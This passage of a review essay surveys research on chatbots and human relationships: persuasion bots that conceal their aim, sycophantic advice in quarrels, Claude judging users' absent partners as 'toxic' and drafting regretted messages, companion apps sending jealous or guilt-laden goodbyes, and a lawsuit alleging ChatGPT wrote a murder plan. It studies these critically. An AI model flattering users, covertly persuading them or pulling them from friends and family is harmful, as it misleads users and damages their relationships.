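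The centre is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the researcher writes the question. In the Ukraine experiment, the centre was current government policy, so if the government changed its policy, the chatbot would have to defend the new one. In the immigration experiment, participants said how far they agreed that the United States should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year. A person who was happy with the current number would disagree, and the chatbot would try to make her more open to a reduction. If the statement had proposed an increase, she would still have disagreed, but the chatbot would have tried to make her more open to an increase.

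A popular compromise can still be unfair. In 1910 many people would have welcomed giving the vote to only some women. Hruschka and Appel argue that reducing polarization is not a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist, sexist or homophobic, or when a minority is demanding equal rights. They chose their four issues partly for this reason. Even so, they counted any move towards the centre as less polarization, even though some people at the ends of a scale on gun regulation have thought carefully about the issue.

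A better argument for the midpoint would be practical. Legislators need a compromise to pass a budget, and voters with less extreme views may let them make one. But this depends on the issue, and a compromise can be justified without being the correct opinion for anyone to hold. The argument is also not a reason to use a chatbot that hides its aim. The human persuaders had instructions not to tell their partners what they were trying to do.

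People don't need to move their opinions to the midpoint to feel warmer towards one another. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the agreeing opponent made participants warmer towards the other party without changing their opinions. A chatbot could aim for the same effect and leave people to decide for themselves how many immigrants the country should admit.

### Avatars and the people they represent

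In most synthetic contact so far, people have typed about politics for a few minutes. In *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact*, Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues planned contact closer to a relationship, with seventy white university students talking to a 3D avatar on their phones once a day for three days. In one group the avatar would be Black and say it was Nigerian, and in the other it would be white and say it came from another city in the student's own country.

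The plan follows the contact hypothesis closely. The avatar presents itself as a fellow student to give the two equal status. Each day it first exchanges personal experiences with the student, then brings up the groups they belong to, and finally the two work together on a shared task. The order matters because raising group membership too soon could make the student anxious, but if the avatar's background never comes up, a student who likes it may treat it as an exception. The researchers also planned to measure whether students felt they had come to know the avatar, because parasocial contact depends on this kind of one-sided bond.

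The article, published in June 2025, is a first-stage registered report. Reviewers approve the plan before the study takes place, so that the results cannot influence the method. The article therefore contains no findings and is not evidence that Black avatars reduce prejudice. The study would also be small. The researchers calculated that 64 participants would be enough to detect an effect size of about 0.36, but the study could easily miss a weaker effect.

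People may also react differently to artificial and real members of a group. According to the University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions*, participants in a negotiation study judged Black bots more competent than white or Asian ones, in contrast to earlier findings about people. One of the researchers suggested that Black bots stood out because they are so unusual. A white student could therefore admire a Black bot without thinking any better of Black classmates. The VICTR Lab's *Intergroup contact in VR Publication* describes a virtual reality experiment with 262 Americans, in which participants who took on a stranger's face became more accepting of virtual humans from another group. This result also concerns virtual humans, whereas studying prejudice requires measuring attitudes toward real people.

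In 2025, the United Nations University drew criticism for AI avatars that spoke as refugees, because an invented person was speaking for real ones. Part of the worry is that the avatars may misrepresent refugees' views. The party bots exaggerated the views of Democrats and Republicans even though both groups post many opinions online, and a model has much less to draw on for the views of people in a refugee camp. Developers could reduce the error by checking an avatar's answers against surveys of refugees, as the party-bot researchers suggest doing with surveys of partisans.

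Even if an avatar were accurate, part of the objection would remain. A refugee can refuse a question, change the subject or say something the organisers would rather not hear, while an avatar says what its developers and model allow. The avatar may also take up time and attention that would otherwise have gone to a refugee. This matters more for people who are seldom heard than for Republicans, who have politicians and television channels to speak for them.

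One reply is that many users would never have met a refugee anyway. For some, the choice may be between an avatar and nothing, but a recording can also be an option. Canvassers who followed those in Miami reduced prejudice by showing voters a video of a transgender woman describing her own experience. A chatbot could similarly show testimony from a refugee who had agreed to tell their own story, then discuss it with the user.

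The agreeing opponent raises a milder version of the same problem. Some real Republicans agree with a given Democrat about tariffs or abortion, but talking to a chatbot that presents one doesn't show users how common they are. Participants seem to have noticed the problem, since they rated the agreeing opponents and disagreeing allies as less accurate representatives of their parties. A chatbot could tell users what share of the party holds the view, which would make the encounter more honest but perhaps less effective.

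### Putting real people in touch

An AI can also help members of different groups talk to each other. Sahab and colleagues (2024) tested this in live online discussions among 128 Afghans from three ethnic groups. A conversational AI facilitated the discussions, using software that picks out the claims and arguments in what people write. The AI made participants less anxious about the other ethnic groups and less prejudiced against them.

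In this design the AI doesn't have to imitate anybody. If a participant says something surprising about life in her community, it comes from her own experience. Participants can also stay in touch afterwards, as some of the mixed football teams in Iraq did. But they have to be willing to turn up and they need a common language, and bringing several people together at the same time is harder than opening a chat window. Tessler and colleagues (2024) and Konya and colleagues (2025) avoided the timing problem by having people give their views to an AI that looked for common ground, instead of talking to each other. That may help a group agree on a statement, but it gives members less of a chance to get to know one another.

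A facilitator's choice of topic could also matter. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* cites an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in which Democrats and Republicans became less polarized after telling each other about their perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements. The artificial partisans, by contrast, made people feel warmer toward the other side while talking about politics. The researchers suggest that people can take in an opposing view more easily when no human opponent is there to judge them.

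This would make a bot useful for practice. Walter notes that Braver Angels, an American citizens' movement that tries to reduce polarization, already lets its members rehearse difficult political conversations with AI characters and coaches them as they go. An AI companion could similarly play a neighbour for the man who complains about his new neighbours, while he works out how to introduce himself, without presenting its replies as the real neighbour's views.

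The best evidence that such practice leads to real contact comes from another of the experiments with partisan chatbots. After five minutes with either a bot from the other party or the bot that debated cats and dogs, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans could choose between spending three minutes with a real supporter of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about death. Of those who had met the partisan bot, 67% chose the real person, compared with 61% of the cats-and-dogs group. However, the researchers had someone ready for participants to meet, whereas the man with the new neighbours would have to approach them himself.

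## Flattering advice about friends, partners and family

In the experiments on prejudice and politics, researchers instructed the chatbots to change people's minds or play a character. A sycophantic chatbot can affect how a user feels about a sister or partner without such instructions, just by taking the user's side.

Early research on sycophancy dealt mostly with facts, for instance whether a model would agree that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user wrote, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you".

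In one example, a person asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. As The Decoder reports, the most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate, which shifted the blame to the park. When a user writes about a quarrel, the same kind of reply can shift the blame to a friend or relative who isn't there to answer.

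### Where the flattery comes from

Developers usually train a chatbot in three main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, people or other AI models compare pairs of replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones.

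Suppose a student complains that her flatmate played loud music the night before an exam. One reply calls the flatmate inconsiderate, and another asks whether the flatmate knew about the exam. Even if people choose the first reply only slightly more often, training a model on thousands of such comparisons can teach it to side with the user.

People seem to like such replies. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study led by Mrinank Sharma, which found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic replies and that models trained to predict people's choices often score those replies higher too.

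But Yang and colleagues doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table shows the average percentage of replies that an AI judge classed as socially sycophantic.

| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
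| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. With two other sycophancy tests included, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

User approval could still have contributed indirectly. Larger AI models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples, and the small models may have picked up flattery by imitating them. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not hold for larger models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. User approval is therefore a plausible cause of sycophancy but probably not the only one, so a developer who changes only the preference stage may leave much of the flattery in place.

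### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, and seven that anyone can download, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They gave the models three kinds of message:

- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong (the researchers chose posts where readers had ruled against the writer)
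- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated from the human rate of zero on the Reddit posts. On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

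The human rate is zero because of which posts were chosen, since the researchers counted the community's verdict as the human answer. Some readers probably disagreed with that verdict. For the general requests, the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) took its human answers from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Strangers and columnists have little to lose by being blunt. The woman whose sister never calls would more likely ask a friend, who might well take her side too, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do.

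In spring 2026, Klem and Peters tested newer models with a method that depends less on Reddit readers' opinions (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026). They presented 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each party's point of view, and asked the model each time whether the writer was in the wrong. A model that clears both parties has contradicted itself. They tested the models through both the consumer apps and the programming interface (API) that developers use.

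| Model | Cleared both parties, in the app | Cleared both parties, through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

The models could only answer "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", so they could not say that both people had a point. Some of the contradictions may reflect this limited choice of answers more than flattery. But the limit cannot explain why three of the four models cleared both people about twice as often in the app as through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, though their study could not identify the cause. Most research uses the API (96% of 113 studies in one review), so it may underestimate how much flattery ordinary users get.

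Other measures of social sycophancy are harder to interpret. When Reddit had judged a writer to be in the wrong, about 89% to 96% of the apps' replies validated the writer's feelings or perspective, but Klem and Peters note that validation can also be appropriate empathy. For example, a companion can tell the woman that her sister's silence must hurt without agreeing that her sister is selfish. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the same test for counting warmth as sycophancy, and finds that deliberately cold replies could pass it.

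Developers have reduced sycophancy in some later models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 25% of conversations seeking relationship advice, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking personal guidance. Users pushed back more often in relationship conversations, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations in which users push back in this way. In a test on real relationship conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

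The improvement seems to have continued. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and Opus 5 a score of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is less sycophantic. But *SyPS* (2026) warns that a model can look only moderately sycophantic overall and still change its judgement when a user is distressed or asks for reassurance.

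### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Reddit readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models did.

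Afterwards, all participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares the sycophantic replies with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
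| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Of the three, the live chats most resemble how people use a companion. The 10% drop in willingness to repair was 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, so the average participant was still slightly more willing than unwilling to make peace. Judging by the margins of error, the effect size was about 0.25 for willingness to repair and 0.6 for the sense of being right. A conversation can evidently strengthen people's belief that they were right more than it reduces their willingness to make peace.

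Some participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones. Writing a letter for a study takes more effort than choosing an answer on a questionnaire, though it still differs from sending one.

The second experiment varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply, though AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated their advice more highly, but the flattery affected participants' judgement about equally either way. Telling users they are talking to an AI therefore seems unlikely to protect them. A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference either, so the effect came from the endorsement. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants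 often described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the flattering chatbot with one that criticised participants. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, not from flattery making them more self-righteous. In the imagined conflicts, the criticism matched the readers' verdict. But in the live chats nobody knew who was right, and the critical chatbot heard only the participants' side, so it may have criticised some people who had nothing to apologise for.

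### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people and includes a neutral chatbot. The researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's views or to present several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tended to flatter users even without being told to, they added a second step to remove any remaining praise from the neutral version's replies.

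The first three studies examined what people want from a conversation about a personal problem. People said they valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI. When another group tried the chatbots, the sycophantic one gave them more of both than the neutral one did. In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make this person understand them (effect size 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). If the woman feels that way after telling her companion about her sister, she may not raise the subject with anyone who knows both sisters.

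The fourth study, a three-week trial with 1,364 people, is the most relevant to companions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Each chatbot user had 12 conversations, on topics such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake.

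Both groups were fairly satisfied with their real social interactions, but users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less so, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one (effect size 0.20). The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

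Ibrahim and colleagues think people judged their friends and relatives against the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives, but the researchers did not randomise this gap. A participant who had a bad week with friends might have reported both less satisfaction and a smaller gap, whatever the chatbot said.

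The satisfaction result also calls for caution because the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Three of those four, including how well participants felt other people understood them, did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The fourth was whether participants preferred to ask AI or people for advice. Another reason for caution is that the chatbots did not retain earlier conversations, whereas many AI companions do.

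The group with no chatbot could in principle show whether flattery is worse than no AI at all. But the article gives no satisfaction score for this group, whose members filled in only the first and last surveys. The difference of 0.19 points might mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction, that the neutral one raised it, or both. Neutral advice could plausibly help, since someone who has considered her brother's side of an argument may have a better conversation with him afterwards. Even a satisfaction score for the no-AI group would not fully separate these explanations, because its members also did not have the 12 occasions to think about their personal problems.

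In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without being told which was which. About 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of personalities may therefore do little to reduce flattery. Warnings may not help much either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a later paper by Ibrahim and others as finding that warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not its influence on them.

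### Feeling right without blaming the other person

The chatbot replies that Cheng and colleagues studied offer some support for the idea that a chatbot which takes the user's side also makes the user think worse of the other person. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and the researchers suggest that this narrows users' attention to themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that their sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused advice than their other chatbots.

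But Ibrahim and colleagues did not find the expected effect in an additional preregistered study with 1,099 participants. People who had discussed a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective, than people who had used the neutral one. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the two chatbots, the study would usually have detected an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations or more, so a large effect after one conversation is unlikely.

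The two sets of results could both be right. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, and a chatbot that tells people they behaved badly may make them think more about the other person. A neutral chatbot might not do this, in which case flattery would look harmful only when compared with criticism. The researchers also asked different questions. The woman could feel entirely justified in not calling her sister without thinking that her sister is a bad person.

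People may also arrive with firm opinions about those they know well. The woman has lived with or near her sister for 30 years, so ten minutes of agreement may add little to what she already thinks of her. The study of blame covered only one conversation, so it can't show whether the effect of agreement builds up over months. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to sycophantic, neutral or critical chatbots for several weeks, and regularly ask how warmly they feel towards the person they are complaining about.

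So far, there is better evidence that flattery makes people feel more justified than that it makes them dislike anyone. Feeling more justified can still harm a relationship, because someone who feels no need to apologise may leave a quarrel unresolved.

### Verdicts on people who are absent

Experiments with a few thousand volunteers are weak evidence of how often chatbots pass judgement on users' partners in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models classified and summarised the conversations, and the researchers worked from the results. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude.

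Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The 25% rate for sycophancy in relationship advice is not comparable with these rates because it also includes milder flattery and covers only conversations in which people asked what to do.

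In one group of severe cases, Claude confidently called users' romantic partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "manipulative" and told users "you must leave" or "block them". (These phrases come from AI-written summaries and may not be exact quotations.) Users had asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", and they rarely objected to the answers. Some of these conversations lasted 200 exchanges. Conversations that could leave users with false beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt, which neither the user nor Claude could observe.

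In about 50 cases, users apparently acted on such advice by sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write, and many regretted it. A typical comment, according to one summary, was "it wasn't me." The researchers could see regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it, so there were probably more cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or moral judgement and regretted it, but users who had apparently come to hold false beliefs still gave favourable ratings. People who choose to rate a conversation are not typical users. They also rated whole conversations,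 so their approval may have had little to do with the verdicts.

Training directly on such ratings might encourage Claude to give more verdicts. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented messages, and the preference model picked the best. This barely changed how often the harmful kind of reply appeared. Anthropic's training had apparently removed most of the bias found in users' ratings, but the preference model did not discourage the behaviour.

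### When the partner is abusive

Some partners are abusive. A person living with one may have heard for years that every relationship has two sides, perhaps from relatives who want to keep the family together or mutual friends who don't want to choose between the couple. A chatbot that calls the partner abusive could help that person more than one that asks how the partner's week has been. The person may also have nobody else to ask. Anthropic found that some people turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

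The research is limited in the way this objection describes. Sharma and colleagues could not check what Claude's users said about their partners, so some of the verdicts they flagged may have been correct. Among the most vulnerable users, they found people who described domestic violence and strangulation, and they argue that safety should come first in such cases. Cheng and colleagues deliberately avoided serious conflicts in their experiments. They count a greater willingness to apologise as a good result, but a woman whose husband hits her when dinner is late has nothing to apologise for. A companion trained always to defend the absent person would wrongly defend her husband.

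Even so, sycophancy is a poor safeguard against abuse. A chatbot's verdict is useful only if it would have been different in a different case. The consumer apps that Klem and Peters tested cleared both parties in 21% to 45% of conflicts, so an abusive husband who described his wife as manipulative might get the same support as she would. That support could strengthen his belief that he is the injured party.

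A companion can take an account of abuse seriously without diagnosing someone it has never met. If a user writes that her boyfriend reads her messages and forbids her to see her friends, the companion can say that these are common signs of controlling behaviour. It can ask whether she feels safe and tell her how to reach a domestic violence service, all without deciding whether he is a narcissist. This response differs from that of the neutral chatbot in the three-week trial, which had instructions to remain impartial.

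Some people in abusive relationships want reassurance that they are not being abused. A sycophantic companion would also agree with a user who writes that her boyfriend only shouts and breaks things because he is under stress, and asks it to confirm that she is overreacting.

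## Companion apps and users' ties to other people

Some AI companions have sent messages objecting to their users seeing friends. When a boyfriend does this whenever his girlfriend sees her friends, it is a common sign of controlling behaviour. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call this trait "high attachment anxiety", which covers messages that sound needy, make users feel guilty about spending time with other people, or turn hostile when a user has been away.

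### Jealousy and guilty goodbyes

The best-known example came from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. The reporter Kevin Roose mentioned that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. The chatbot replied, "Your spouse and you don't love each other", and told Roose that he was in love with it instead. Bing was a search assistant, so products not sold as companions can also produce such messages. Replika users have compared similar experiences on Reddit, where one reported that a companion had said several times that "he prefers I don't date anyone else but him".

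Other messages don't mention anyone else but still make it harder for the user to leave. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that popular companion apps commonly sent manipulative replies to users who said goodbye. Some replies appealed to guilt, while others hinted that the user would miss something or implied that the user needed the chatbot's permission to go.

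Knox and colleagues suggest several causes. A company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking may unintentionally reward clinginess. Language models also learn from novels and online forums, which contain many jealous lovers. Some users also ask for it, and Character.AI offers a character called "possessive boyfriend". A user who picks that character for an evening's drama has chosen the possessiveness, unlike one whose companion becomes possessive after months of friendly conversation.

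The examples come from news reports, Reddit and science fiction, and Knox and colleagues present their account of causes and harms as hypotheses. The examples show that companions sometimes send such messages, but not how often, or how many users see less of their friends as a result.

Removing jealous messages would solve only part of the problem, because companions can compete with friends in other ways. Most chatbots handle group conversations poorly, so people usually talk to them alone. Knox and colleagues also raise the possibility that companions will one day be better at relationships than people are, in which case human friends may come to seem like hard work. In a mild version of this effect, users in the three-week trial of flattering chatbots became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions.

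### What users write to their companions

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied the users' side of these conversations. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate too much emotional reliance on an AI, such as letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. They also listed 35 kinds of harm, including loneliness and the loss of human relationships. Keeping the two lists separate let them check whether reliance and harm occur together.

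They then applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, leaving out pure role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and at least one harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

Some of the behaviours behind the 63.2% figure are mild. The most widespread was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one example was a user asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Signs of withdrawal from other people were much rarer. Users described the AI as uniquely able to meet their needs in five conversations, and said they had no need to talk to others in five, each about 4% of the total.

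The 10.5% figure also needs careful interpretation. Negative emotions were the most common harm, and they included a woman's regret at having made fun of her boyfriend's interests. She felt this regret after discussing those interests with her chatbot, and it may have been good for the relationship. The researchers found only one case in which the AI had displaced a human relationship and one that involved a divorce.

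However, a transcript doesn't show whether a user has lost touch with friends. Many of the conversations were also short. Only 63 people in the wider donor group had files with usable dates, and half of those files covered about two and a half hours or less. Withdrawal from friends would probably take longer than that to develop and become visible.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three freely downloadable AI models could detect the 14 behaviours, a task companies might want to automate. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. At least one set-up did well on 12 behaviours, and the best score for detecting users' claims that only the AI could meet their needs was 0.957. But every set-up missed all five statements about not needing to talk to others, which are one of the clearest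 signs of withdrawal.

Even the high scores would fall in real use. The test contained one real example for every four other messages, whereas claims that only the AI would do appeared just 16 times in 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector caught all 16 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest:

- False alarms: 0.01 × 12,710 ≈ 127
- Share of alerts that are correct: 16 / (16 + 127) ≈ 11%

A company could reasonably use such a detector to prompt a gentle question about who else the user might talk to, but the detector's result would be a poor reason to lock anyone out of an app. Nguyen and colleagues likewise argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence.

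### Lawsuits over family ties

Several lawsuits in the United States allege that a chatbot came between users and their families. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI. She alleges that he became deeply attached to one of its characters, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his offline activities before he died by suicide. Knox and colleagues, citing press coverage, write that the chatbot was repeatedly possessive and asked him to "come home" to it shortly before his death. Another suit alleged that Character.AI's companions had alienated children from their parents. In 2025 Knox and colleagues wrote that the cases were at "very preliminary stages" and that it was unclear whether they would succeed.

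In a newer case, James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 5 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). The complaint, as Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises it, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing if they divorced, and that it then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. The suit makes nine legal claims and is only a month old, so these remain allegations.

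If the allegations are true, the case is an extreme version of the judgments about absent partners that Anthropic's researchers found in conversations with Claude. ChatGPT would have had only the wife's account of the marriage. But the complaint is also one-sided, since the husband's lawyers wrote it.

OpenAI faces many other suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated cases on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more at about the same time. Many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled over its social media products.

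Plaintiffs may find it hard to win. Knox and colleagues note that US courts mostly rejected similar suits against video game makers, who argued that players' existing tendencies caused the harm. People whose injury is purely emotional also get less help from the law. A woman who slowly loses touch with her sister because she prefers talking to a companion would therefore have little chance in court, although her situation is probably far more common than a poisoning. For researchers, the most useful result of these cases might be company records showing whether developers knew their products were drawing people away from others.

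### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can test whether AI displaces human contact by having people who already use AI give it up. In a trial from May to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

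Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared dealt with relationships or personal reflection. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
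| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| People spoken to each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |

These effects are small, but the daily differences grew over the fortnight. About 8% of the two-week group explained that they had turned to other people for things they would normally have asked an AI, for instance by getting recipes from relatives or brainstorming with colleagues. Even practical questions like these give people a reason to contact each other. However, about 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

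Two weeks after the ban ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also said they were using AI less, but the records some participants shared showed no significant difference.

Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have used the two weeks without AI to see more of their friends. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed the people most attached to AI. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

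The trial provides fairly good evidence that ordinary AI use slightly reduces contact with other people. It provides less evidence about how users feel towards them, since people can see others more often without liking them more. The nearest measure was satisfaction with social interactions, where the difference was just short of statistical significance.

### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The games make a better comparison than doing nothing because both activities are solitary and involve typing words into an app.

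The Replika and word-game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", which includes things like feeling that one belongs in a community. They also did not differ in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the word-game group. This difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

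The trial ended with about 78 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would very likely have missed an effect as small as the one in the deactivation trial. The participants also had not sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them to keep sensitive information out of the chats. The result makes a large effect on newcomers unlikely, but people who have confided in Replika for years may respond differently.

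Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that companions influence people's social lives by seeming humanlike. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the trial's random assignment. People who saw Replika as humanlike did not score differently on the social health scale. People who played word games also reported larger effects on their relationships if they saw the games as humanlike, so some people may simply give higher ratings to everything.

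### Lonely people and heavy users

People who choose to use an AI companion often have fewer friends to begin with. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Almost 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but just over half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

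Heavy use was linked to lower well-being among people with small social networks, especially if companionship was their main reason for using the app. Telling the chatbot more sensitive things was also linked to lower well-being, even though confiding in other people is usually linked to higher well-being. But heavy users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had high well-being scores.

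According to Stanford, users with few offline ties felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. The study cannot establish that seeking support made them lonelier, because the researchers did not randomly assign users to do so. A divorce, for example, could leave a man lonely and with few people to talk to, and also lead him to tell a chatbot a great deal.

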